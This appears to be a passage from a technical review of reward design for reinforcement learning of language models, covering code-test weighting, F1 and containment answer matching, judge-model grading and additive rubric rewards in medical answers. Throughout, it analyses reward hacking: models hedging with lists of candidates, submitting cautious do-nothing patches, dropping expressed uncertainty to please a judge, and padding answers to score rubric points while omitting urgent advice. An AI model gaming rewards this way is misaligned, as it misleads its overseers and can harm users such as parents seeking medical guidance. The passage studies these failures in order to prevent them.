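Wang and colleagues argue that the cardinality bias arises because easy tests raise the group average so much that a program that passes a hard test can still end up below it. Their second example has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 and one hard test with a pass rate of 0.20. Program B passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones. With difficulty weights alone, its advantage is −0.21.

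The average reward in a group is the sum of each test's weight times its pass rate. Subtracting it from a program's own reward therefore gives

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(p_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is 1 if program *i* passes test *j* and 0 otherwise. Passing a test with a pass rate of 0.95 adds only 0.05 times its weight to the advantage, while failing it subtracts 0.95 times its weight. A test that every program passes adds exactly zero, so a thousand such tests have no more effect than one.

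In the example, the easy tests contribute 0.15 × (90 − 95) = −0.75 to B's advantage, and the hard test contributes 0.67 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.54. B falls below average because it fails ten easy tests while the average program fails five. If B had passed 95 easy tests, its advantage would be 0.54.

An appendix to *VeRPO* gives a formal proof of the effect, but only for the group average. It divides the tests into mastered and unmastered ones and shows that the mastered tests can supply most of the average when there are enough of them. That is correct, but each program's own reward contains the same easy points, so subtracting the average cancels them. The proof leaves open whether a large number of easy tests distorts the advantages.

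Easy tests can distort advantages when a program fails them. If program B fails ten tests because of ten separate faults, it may well be the worse program and deserve its negative advantage. If one mistake in handling an empty list causes all ten failures, the reward counts that small mistake ten times. A correction based on pass rates addresses this only indirectly, because the distortion comes from tests that fail together.

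Dividing by the number of similar tests fixes B's case by raising its advantage to 0.53, but it also makes easy tests count for almost nothing. A program that fails all 100 easy tests and passes the hard one gets an advantage of 0.39, while one that passes all the easy tests and fails the hard one gets −0.13. The first kind of program is plausible, since one that always prints −1 passes any hard test whose answer is −1. Neither program earns VeRPO's reward for full success, so that reward does not reverse the order.

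Faulty tests cause a related problem, because a test with a wrong expected output looks hard. Suppose 19 sound tests each have a pass rate of 0.6, and a faulty one has a pass rate of 0.1. A correct program passes the 19 sound tests and earns 0.30. A wrong program that passes ten of them and also passes the faulty one earns 0.98. Difficulty weights therefore need cleaner tests than the plain pass rate does. Xiaomi removed problems whose reference solution failed a test, and Wang and colleagues trained on problems that others had already filtered and checked.

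### An outside test on software projects

In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried several of these rewards on agents that fix bugs in real software. The agent reads a bug report, edits the project and submits a patch. Most of the tests check existing features and pass before the agent edits anything. Only a few check the requested change.

The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on 4,455 such tasks with eight rollouts per task. The model was then tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Performance collapsed early in training when the reward was the raw pass rate, and it also dropped clearly when the tests had weights fixed in advance.

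The collapse fits the formula for the advantage. A patch that changes nothing passes all the old tests, but an attempted repair may fail some of them. When the reward was the pass rate, the average loss from breaking existing features was 3.71 times the average gain from making progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3 per cent of the positive advantages. Occasional failures on the easy tests were therefore training the model to be cautious.

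Xu and colleagues dealt directly with tests that fail together. CodeLift puts tests with identical results across the group's patches into one test group, and patches with identical results into one patch group. A test group's weight is proportional to the share of patch groups that fail it, so tests that every patch passes get a weight of zero.

Suppose a task has eight old tests that all depend on one module, another old test that every patch passes, and one test of the new feature. One patch does nothing and passes nine tests, a pass rate of 0.9. Another adds the feature but breaks the module, so it passes two, a pass rate of 0.2. CodeLift counts the eight tests as one group with the same weight as the feature test, and gives no weight to the test that every patch passes, so both patches earn 0.5. A patch that adds the feature and breaks nothing earns 1.

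The method also scores the unfinished project each time the agent runs its own tests, so that useful early edits get credit even if later ones undo them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved per attempt:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| All-or-nothing | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Weights adapted from VeRPO | 34.45 | 19.50 |
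| CodeLift, final patches only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift, with unfinished versions | 38.30 | 20.16 |

VeRPO's weights matched the all-or-nothing reward on Verified and beat it by almost three points on Pro, or about eight tasks out of 266. Grouping the tests by their results did slightly better on both benchmarks. On Verified, most of CodeLift's gain came from scoring unfinished versions, which required an average of 2.35 extra test runs per rollout.

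Xu and colleagues trained every method with the same random seed, so random variation between runs may account for part of the gaps. The model with the all-or-nothing reward scored between 30.4 and 35.0 per cent on Verified late in training, which makes a lead of one or two points hard to distinguish from this variation. CodeLift's gain on Pro is also less certain because OpenAI's audit found many broken tasks in that benchmark.

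### Why weighting helped in one study and not the other

Li and colleagues gave the model one turn per problem, the setting where VeRPO gains least. Its average single-turn gain of 1.26 points is smaller than some of the gaps between single runs in their study. With several turns, VeRPO can give different advantages to a good first program and a bad revision in the same rollout, while a single-turn method has only one program to score.

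Partial credit could also help less on Li and colleagues' training problems, because the all-or-nothing run solved 77 per cent of them. In Wang and colleagues' multi-turn runs, well over half of the groups gave no signal under an all-or-nothing reward. The choice of model is less likely to explain the different results, because both studies trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. With that model, VeRPO gained 3.53 points on average, while Li and colleagues' pass-rate run lost 2.2.

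The reward itself also differed. Li and colleagues used fixed weights and did not correct them for the number of tests, and VeRPO's weights brought little gain without that correction. Li and colleagues also trained their reweighted run with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and that division lowered VeRPO's score on CodeElo by 2.4 points. The division cannot fully explain why they saw no gain, because the plain pass rate did not help them under RLOO either, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

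They also had no separate reward for full success, which added 2.8 points to VeRPO's CodeElo result. Without that reward, a program that fails only one lightly weighted test gets nearly the same reward as a correct one. On the software tasks, Xu and colleagues ran versions of both weighting schemes under the same conditions, and performance dropped with the fixed weights but not with VeRPO's. The two versions differed in several ways, so it is uncertain how much each difference matters.

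### Pass rate first, full success later

Weights and bonuses keep partial credit in the reward until the end of training, while staged training drops it partway through. Sun and colleagues switched from the pass rate to an all-or-nothing reward on the Manufactoria puzzles, which raised the model's rate of full solutions from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent.

After the switch, a program that passes only the easy tests earns nothing, so the pass-rate reward only has to raise the chance of a full solution far enough above zero for training to find one. Each update in the experiments used 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. If one program in 10,000 succeeds, a full solution turns up about once in 13 updates. At a success rate of 1 per cent, there are seven or eight in every update on average. This may explain why the model's scores barely moved for about 450 updates and then rose suddenly,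 since each success makes the next one more likely.

Sun and colleagues tried to make the sudden rise come earlier. They stored successful answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise did come earlier, but the model took longer to reach its final level, probably because the stored answers came from older versions of the model. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after being shown the failures.

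Starting with the pass rate also made training faster and smoother on problems that the model could already solve occasionally, but it was not always necessary there. In another experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it could solve some of the basic problems before training. With an all-or-nothing reward from the start, its share of full solutions on the training problems jumped to about 70 per cent after about 200 updates.

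The switch from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward can come too late. If the model writes only brute-force programs by then, they all earn zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The partial-credit stage is therefore safest when the easy tests require skills that a full solution also needs.

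## Listing several candidate answers

Many training questions have a short reference answer, such as a name, a date or a number, instead of unit tests. An uncertain model may list two or three candidates. Whether this increases the reward depends on how the verifier compares the answer with the reference.

### What three matching rules pay for a list

Exact match pays only for an answer identical to the reference, usually after a program has removed capital letters and punctuation from both. Containment pays 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. Word-level F1, the balance of precision and recall, depends only on the number of words in the answer (*a*), in the reference (*b*) and in common (*o*):

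$$F_1 = \frac{2o}{a + b}$$

Suppose an answer lists *k* candidates, one of them right. If each candidate has *m* words, the same number as the reference, and no two candidates share a word, the answer has *km* words and *m* of them overlap with the reference. F1 is then 2*m* / (*km* + *m*) = 2 / (*k* + 1), which is 0.67 for two candidates, 0.5 for three and 0.4 for four. Containment gives a score of 1 for a list of any length, and exact match gives 0 for any list with more than one candidate.

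Now suppose the model thinks candidate A is right with probability 0.4, B with 0.3, C with 0.2 and D with 0.1. The expected rewards are:

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.467 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The best answer has one candidate under exact match, two under F1 and all four under containment. F1 therefore limits hedging without ending it.

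Under F1, adding a second candidate raises the expected score when it is more than half as likely as the first, because (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) × 2/3 is then greater than *p*<sub>1</sub>. In general, adding a candidate to a list of *k* raises the expected score when its probability exceeds the combined probability of the candidates already listed divided by *k* + 1. In the example, C's probability is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.233.

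A model that is more than two-thirds sure of one answer cannot raise its expected score by adding another, but a model with no idea which answer is right can raise it by listing them all. With ten equally likely candidates, one guess scores 0.1 on average and the full list scores 2/11, or about 0.18. Hedging therefore helps most on the questions a model cannot yet answer, which are also the ones for which developers want to give partial credit.

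Some questions contain the candidate answers, such as which of two films came out first. The model can copy both titles without looking anything up. If the titles are equally long and share no words, this always gives an F1 of 0.67, so finding out the answer and giving one title scores higher on average only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

The length of the candidates also matters. If the first candidate is the five-word "Frederick William I of Prussia", adding a one-word alternative reduces F1 only from 1 to 10/11 when the long name is right. When the short one is right, the list scores 2/7. Adding the short name therefore raises expected F1 if it is at least about a third as likely to be right as the long one.

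F1 can also give a wrong answer partial credit for sharing words with the reference. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared F1 with a judge model's verdicts on 1,176 answers from agents that search the web. One agent gave a director's birthday as June 16, 1909, when the reference was June 16, 1911. The answer scored 0.67 on F1, the same as a list of two names when one of them is right.

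If a model assigns equal probability to 1909 and 1911, a single date scores (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83 on average, and "June 16, 1911, 1909" scores 6/7 = 0.86 whichever year is right. Hedging gains only 0.02, compared with 0.17 for two equally likely names with no words in common, because a date with the wrong year already gets an F1 of 0.67.

### Scoring rules that make a list pay less

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. The more general F-beta score gives precision more weight when its parameter β is below 1. A list of *k* candidates that includes the right one earns (1 + β²) / (β² + *k*), so adding a second candidate raises the expected score only if its probability exceeds *p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 + β²). At β = 0.5, the second candidate must be more than 80 per cent as likely as the first.

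At β = 0 the reward is precision alone. The list earns 1/*k*, and adding a second candidate never raises the expected reward, because the second is never more likely to be correct than the first. But precision ignores whatever the answer leaves out, so the answer "of" has a precision of 1 when the reference is "Frederick William I of Prussia".

In theory, squaring F1 also discourages listing. A list of two that includes the right answer then earns 0.44, so adding a second candidate to the model's best guess would raise the expected score only if the second were more than 1.25 times as likely to be right. Any power above about 1.71 discourages lists of every length. The same power works for every question, as long as the candidates are equally long and share no words, whereas in the bag exercise the power needed to discourage brute force grew as the model's success rate fell. However, squaring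 also lowers the score of right answers that contain an extra word. "Dr. Socrates (1935)" has an F1 of 0.8 against the reference "Dr. Socrates", and squaring reduces this to 0.64.

These calculations use the expected reward, and GRPO can still favour the list. Consider a group of four rollouts in which two answer A, one lists A and B, and one answers C. Over many questions like this one, A is right 40 per cent of the time, B 30, C 20 and D 10. The average advantages are:

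| Reward | GRPO, answer A | GRPO, list of A and B | RLOO, answer A | RLOO, list of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | −0.06 | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Squared F1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Exact match | 0.28 | −0.52 | 0.20 | −0.33 |

When B is right, the list is the only rollout with a nonzero reward, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 whether that reward is 1, 0.67 or 0.44. In this group, squaring F1 makes the single answer the better choice under RLOO but not under GRPO.

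A different approach is to subtract points. Suppose each right candidate earns 1 and each wrong one costs *c*. Naming a candidate with probability *p* then adds *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* to the expected reward, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). The model should list every candidate above that threshold and leave out the rest:

| Deduction *c* | Threshold | Best answer with beliefs 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | Expected reward |
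|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | A, B, C, D | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | A, B | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | A | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | No answer | 0 |

Once *c* exceeds two-thirds, this model does best by not answering. No single value of *c* leads to exactly one answer on every question. If the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45, *c* must exceed 0.82 to stop the model from listing the second. If the best candidate has a probability of 0.2, any *c* above 0.25 leads the model to give no answer.

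Early in training, a model is rarely sure of anything, so every response in a group may decline to answer, which leaves no training signal. Developers could avoid this by deducting reward only for wrong candidates after the first. With a deduction of 1, a second candidate would then never raise the expected reward, because its probability of being correct cannot exceed one half. However, exempting the first candidate also removes the incentive to decline when declining is better, as it may be when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

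### Questions with several correct answers

Listing is the right thing to do when a question has more than one answer. The verifier then has to tell a complete answer from an indiscriminate one. Take a multiple-choice question with five options, of which B and D are right:

| Options chosen | Recall | F1 | Share of options marked correctly | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
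| B | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, D, E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Recall, the share of right options that the model chose, gives full marks for choosing every option. If two of five options are right, choosing all five earns an F1 of 0.57, while choosing two at random earns 0.4 on average. The incentive to choose everything grows with the number of right options, and if four of the five are right, choosing all five earns an F1 of 0.89.

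The fourth column scores each option as a separate yes-or-no decision and gives the fraction the model got right. Choosing every option earns only 0.4, but an empty answer earns 0.6 because three of the five options are wrong. An unsure model would therefore learn to choose few options or none. Only the exact set rule gives no credit for choosing everything or nothing, but it also gives none to a model that finds just one of the two right options.

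Written answers add another difficulty, because word-level F1 also counts words like "and" that join a list. Wan and colleagues quote a question about which African flags have the same rank as Denmark's when treated as matrices, with the reference answer "Benin and Madagascar". The answer "Benin" is half right, contains nothing false, and has an F1 of 0.5. "Benin and Chad" is also half right but adds a false claim, yet it scores 0.67 because "and" matches too.

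The reference answer may be incomplete. In another of Wan and colleagues' examples, the question is where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot, and the reference answer is only "island Koh Phi Phi", although the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park. Under their version of F1, which counts each distinct word once, "Koh Phi Phi" scores 0.8 and a list of all four places scores 0.36, so the verifier penalizes the fuller answer as if it were hedging.

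Wan and colleagues used a language model to remove questions with this fault and others, such as unclear wording or wrong references. The filter discarded 62 per cent of their original training questions and 39 per cent of a harder set they had added.

### What training runs have found

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest report of answers growing longer during training. They trained models to use a search engine, with a second language model writing the search results to avoid paying for real searches. In preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match, the model "tended to produce excessively long answers", which they interpret as a way to raise the chance of including the right one. They switched the reward to F1.

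Strict exact match cannot explain this behaviour. For their final tests, Sun, Qiao and colleagues define a match as an answer identical to one of the references after normalisation. A long answer earns 0 by that definition, so training would have discouraged it. The reward they dropped probably applied the containment rule under another name, accepting any answer that contained the reference.

In their set-up, each simulated search returns five documents of about 30 words, and the useful ones contain information that answers the question. A model that copied all 150 words into its answer would often include the reference and so score 1 under containment. If the reference had two words, F1 would give the same answer 4/152, or less than 0.03.

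The description of the reward gives no figures for how often long answers appeared. Sun, Qiao and colleagues also used F1 for every method they trained in their main comparison, so the paper does not measure how much the switch helped. *A²Search* reports a rapid rise in the number of answers per question, which is separate evidence that models give more answers when extra ones reduce the reward only slightly.

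Developers have also built in precautions. In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require facts from several documents. The model can search by meaning or by keyword, or read a whole paragraph. It earns up to 1 point for its answer, measured by F1, and up to 1 more for using these tools well.

The model writes its answer between a pair of markers, and the verifier scores only the last answer in a response. If a response contains more than ten opening or closing markers, the verifier caps the answer's reward at 0.25. Gandhi and colleagues describe the cap as a safeguard against a model trying many candidates in one run. It is a second safeguard, since earlier candidates receive no reward anyway.

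Neither rule affects a list inside the last answer. A list of two equally long names, one of them right, still scores 0.67. It also qualifies for a bonus for finishing quickly, which Gandhi and colleagues give only when F1 is above 0.5. A list of three such names scores exactly 0.5 and misses the bonus, but the bonus adds at most 0.135 points.

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) measured hedging directly and found very little. The paper introduces a model, also called SanSi, that returns a probability for each of several stated options instead of writing text. As a test, Gan, Lee and Kang used it as the only verifier in training a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, to answer questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. For each question, the small model sampled eight answers, SanSi received the distinct ones as options, and each answer's reward was the probability SanSi gave it. Training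 did not use the reference answers.

Gan and colleagues trained with four versions of the reward, which differ in how many times SanSi processes a question before it gives its probabilities. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then graded the answers to 3,000 test questions as correct, partial, hedged or wrong. A hedged answer gives several different candidates, one of which is right. At most 0.7 per cent of the answers were hedged under each version.

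The average answer grew from 2.6 words before training to 3.6 with the best version of the reward and 5.5 with the weakest. With the best version, 17.5 per cent of answers contained the reference answer plus other words, up from 2.0 per cent before training. The grader judged 95.6 per cent of these correct and 1.2 per cent hedged. Most of the added words were details, such as the year in "Dr. Socrates (1935)".

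This complicates the interpretation in *ZEROSEARCH*, because answers can grow longer without the model guessing several times. But the result is only weak evidence about F1 or containment, since SanSi's reward works differently. Its probabilities add up to 1 across the options, so a list of A and B competes for probability with A alone and with B alone. Gan and colleagues treat two answers as the same option only if the F1 between them is at least 0.8. A list of two has an F1 of 0.67 with either of its parts, so it counts as a separate option and earns a high reward only if SanSi gives it a higher probability than the single answers.

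F1 could have strongly encouraged the same small model to hedge on comparison questions, where the answer is "yes" or "no", or one of two names in the question. The model got about half of these questions right before training. Writing both possible answers would have scored about 0.67 under F1, compared with about 0.5 for choosing one.

### How judge models treat hedged replies

A verifier can use a language model to check whether the answer means the same as the reference, instead of counting words. Wan and colleagues trained an agent with 7 billion parameters first on F1 and then on the verdict of a small judge model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Training on the judge's verdict gave much better results. It was one of four changes that together raised the share of test questions the agent answered correctly from 61.4 to 71.1 per cent.

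The main reason is that F1 also rejects correct answers. It gave 0 to "56,000" when the reference was "56000", to "Second" when the reference was "2", and to "Trojans" when the reference was "the Trojan side". The small judge agreed with a larger model on 97.6 per cent of the 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues inspected the 28 disagreements and found that the small judge had wrongly accepted an answer in only four.

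How a judge grades a list depends on its instructions. Wan and colleagues told their evaluation judge to give no partial credit. If a question asks for several items, the answer must give the same set as the reference. Answers that express uncertainty, with phrases such as "maybe" or "I think", count as incorrect, and so do answers that add claims that contradict the reference.

Suppose the reference answer is "Starkville". Under these rules, "maybe Starkville or Columbus" counts as incorrect because it is uncertain. "Starkville, Columbus" expresses no doubt, so the verdict depends on whether the judge treats the second name as a conflicting claim or as harmless extra text, which it must ignore under another rule. "I think it is Starkville" counts as incorrect even though the only candidate it names is right.

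If the rule on uncertain wording were used as a training reward, it would teach a model to sound sure. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right would get 0 for "I think it is Starkville" and 0.4 on average for "Starkville", so it could raise its reward by dropping the hedge, without knowing any more.

Gan and colleagues' grader labels replies by the number of candidate answers rather than by tone, so it would label both replies that mention Columbus as hedged and would probably label "I think it is Starkville" as correct. To check the grader, they repeated 500 verdicts with a differently worded instruction, and 97.4 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

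Neither set of checks included answers from a model trained for a long time against the same judge. Such a model may find vague wordings that the judge accepts, a problem that also affects rubrics.

### One field, first answer or last answer

Verifiers can also limit which part of a response counts. In mathematics, models usually write the final answer inside a box so that a program can find it. If the program accepts a response when any box holds the right value, a model can still list ten candidates by writing ten boxes, as it could under the containment rule. Scoring only one box removes the incentive to list several candidates, but developers still have to choose which box to score.

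A grader that scores only the first answer rejects a response in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it. Wan and colleagues' set-up has the same effect, because the episode ends as soon as the agent gives an answer. This matters little there, since the agent reasons in a separate part of each turn and can correct itself before it answers.

Scoring the last answer allows corrections, but it rejects a response that gives the right answer and then changes to a wrong one. The reader also still sees all the earlier candidates. The cap in GRASP also wrongly penalizes some responses, since one that revises its answer ten times and ends with the right one receives 0.25 instead of 1.

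Strict format rules can reject good work for reasons unrelated to the answer. Wan and colleagues ended a training episode without a reward if the agent wrote a malformed answer or tool call. At test time, they instead let the trained agent see an error message and continue, which raised its average score from 0.699 to 0.711.

A rule about which field counts cannot stop a model from listing several answers in that field, so developers may combine it with exact match, which gives a list no credit. But exact match would also reject many right answers, as Gan and colleagues' results show. With their best reward, training raised the share of answers that the grader judged correct from 37.0 to 52.1 per cent, while the share that matched the reference exactly went from 32.5 to 32.2 per cent.

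## Rubrics that add up points

Exact match and F1 both need a short reference answer. A parent's question about a sick baby has no such answer, so developers use a rubric for requests like this. The usual reward is the weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on the criteria, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. They compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including each criterion's importance label, and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10. The software then rescales that score to between 0 and 1.

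Under explicit aggregation, missing a criterion lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the response contains. A judge using implicit aggregation can give 2 out of 10 to a response that omits the central point, however much else it covers, but nobody can recompute that score from the separate verdicts.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They got the strongest results overall from implicit aggregation. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

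The importance labels made little difference. Training with full rubrics led to a score of 37.2 per cent on part of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. Removing the labels led to 38.8 per cent, and keeping only the essential criteria led to 34.9. HealthBench adds up points, which favours broad answers, and training on essential criteria alone gave the model less reward for writing them.

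### How extra points replace the one that matters

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever of 38.5 °C. The rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. One is that the response tells the parent to get the baby urgent medical care, and the other nine cover topics such as how to take a temperature, possible causes and how to keep the baby comfortable.

If a rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each and one is advising urgent care, a long response that omits this advice but meets the other nine criteria scores 0.9. A short response that gives the advice and meets three other criteria scores 0.4. In a group of one such long response and three such short ones, GRPO gives the long response an advantage of 1.73 and each short one −0.58. A response loses 0.1 for omitting the urgent advice but can make up the loss by meeting any one extra criterion, which is called compensation.

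Real rubrics can also give most of the points to a response that gets the main answer wrong. In one training example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, and the reference answer is about 150 units in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. In training, they weighted these types 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the total is 5.3. A response that gets everything right except the recommended dose earns 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81, while one that states only the right dose earns 1 / 5.3 = 0.19.

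### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measured what a model learns from such a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions whose rubrics contain roughly 30 criteria each. A small judge model, Doubao-mini, marked each criterion, and the weighted sum became the reward. They repeated the training with three random seeds and then tested the models on HealthBench in two ways:

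- Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that HealthBench has for each conversation. These are the same kind of criteria as in training, and published work usually reports this score.
- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training. These ask whether the response gets the decision right for this person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

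Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 updates.

The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model answered in 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was to avoid a referral so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

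The researchers then checked whether the reward encouraged this behaviour before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made one kind of edit at a time and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in hundredths of the maximum reward:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
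| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient does not need | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

With about 30 criteria, an average criterion is worth three to four points, so naming one item added as many points as meeting two criteria. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by less than a third of one criterion's points. Harmless rewording changed the score by at least as much, so the reward was barely different with or without the key advice.

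### Other explanations for the fall

Long answers could be the cause, rather than the way the reward adds up points. The researchers tested this and several other explanations while leaving the text of the criteria alone. Every row below the first uses a weighted sum as the reward, and the last column gives the average length in characters:

| Version of the training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length |
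|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Standard | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Half the maximum response length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shortening the average answer by 42 per cent recovered only one point of appropriateness. A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour. The strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but by nearly stopping the learning, since coverage and length also stayed close to those of the untrained model.

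Giving critical criteria more weight did not help either. In the researchers' labels, 13.5 per cent of the criteria were critical. If all criteria started with equal weights, tripling the weights of the critical ones and dropping formatting and duplicate items would give the critical ones about 38 per cent of the points. A response that missed every critical criterion could still earn the other 62 per cent.

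The training data alone did not cause the fall. When the researchers trained the model to imitate responses that had each scored highest of six on the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3. A weighted sum can therefore help pick good answers from an existing set, even though training a model to maximise it makes the answers worse.

The trained model's score fell under every judge, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced all the scores above. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna also scored the trained model far below the untrained one, at 14.4 against 33.7. Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, recorded a loss of only 8.2 points and a 17.7-point gain in coverage. A judge similar to the one used in training is therefore likely to understate this kind of damage.

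### Criteria that count only together

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups, which they call dimensions. Each dimension is a conjunctive group, so it earns its weight only if the response meets all of its criteria. That weight is the sum of the criteria's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does the grouping once, before training.

In the fever example, the urgent advice could join three related criteria in one dimension, and the other six could form two dimensions of three:

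| Response | Weighted sum | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all criteria except the urgent advice | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Meets only the four criteria on urgent care | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Meets two criteria from each dimension | 0.6 | 0 |
| Meets all ten criteria | 1 | 1 |

Grouping removes the reward for scattered points, but the response without the urgent advice still scores higher than the one that covers only urgent care. This is because ProRubric adds up the dimensions, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

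Grouping also changes the gain from improving a single criterion. If the criteria are independent, the gain is the size of the improvement multiplied by the dimension's share of the total weight and the chance of meeting all its other criteria. In the four-criterion dimension, raising one criterion by ten percentage points adds 0.4 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1 = 0.029 to the expected reward if the model meets each of the other three 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.001 if it meets each of them 30 per cent of the time. With a weighted sum, the gain is 0.01 in both cases. Grouping therefore gives a larger incentive than a weighted sum when the model meets each of the other criteria more than about 63 per cent of the time.

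Each dimension also ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for the dimension whatever else the response contains. A weighted sum can subtract points for a fault, but the model can earn them back elsewhere.

One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four dimensions:

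| Dimension | Weight | Example of what cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | No recommendation of urgent medical evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | No CT scan of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon |

A response that never recommends urgent evaluation but satisfies the other three dimensions earns 174 / 233 = 0.75. The rubric's largest dimension rewards a full list of possible causes, so a model that writes long lists earns most of the reward even when it misses the emergency.

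### What grouping recovered

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B again with several ways of combining the criteria, using the same prompts:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in conjunctive groups, word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score (implicit aggregation) | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
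| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit for each dimension | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost, about a third. ProRubric and implicit aggregation each recovered 38 per cent of the loss, and all three methods also raised coverage. No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1, although that model met far fewer of the detailed criteria.

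The version with four levels of credit, which rewards partly satisfied dimensions, did about as well as the version that rewards only complete ones, so the researchers do not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful versions adds up separate scores for each criterion. This suggests that the size of the unit being scored matters more than whether that unit can earn partial credit.

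Even with ProRubric, responses averaged 9,800 characters. Adding correct material can still raise the score, because it may complete another dimension. The researchers also tried adding a criterion that requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, with the same weight as an average ProRubric dimension. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, close to ProRubric's score without the criterion, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage did not fall. They left the criterion out of the method because its requirements are nearly the same as those of the physician criteria in the test.

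### Why some subjects suffered more than others

The researchers also trained models on science questions, everyday dialogue and creative or practical writing. They scored 200 responses per subject on four general questions, such as whether the response deals with the main request first and avoids needless material. The reward columns show the effect of adding material to the untrained model's answers, in hundredths of the maximum reward:

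| Subject | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
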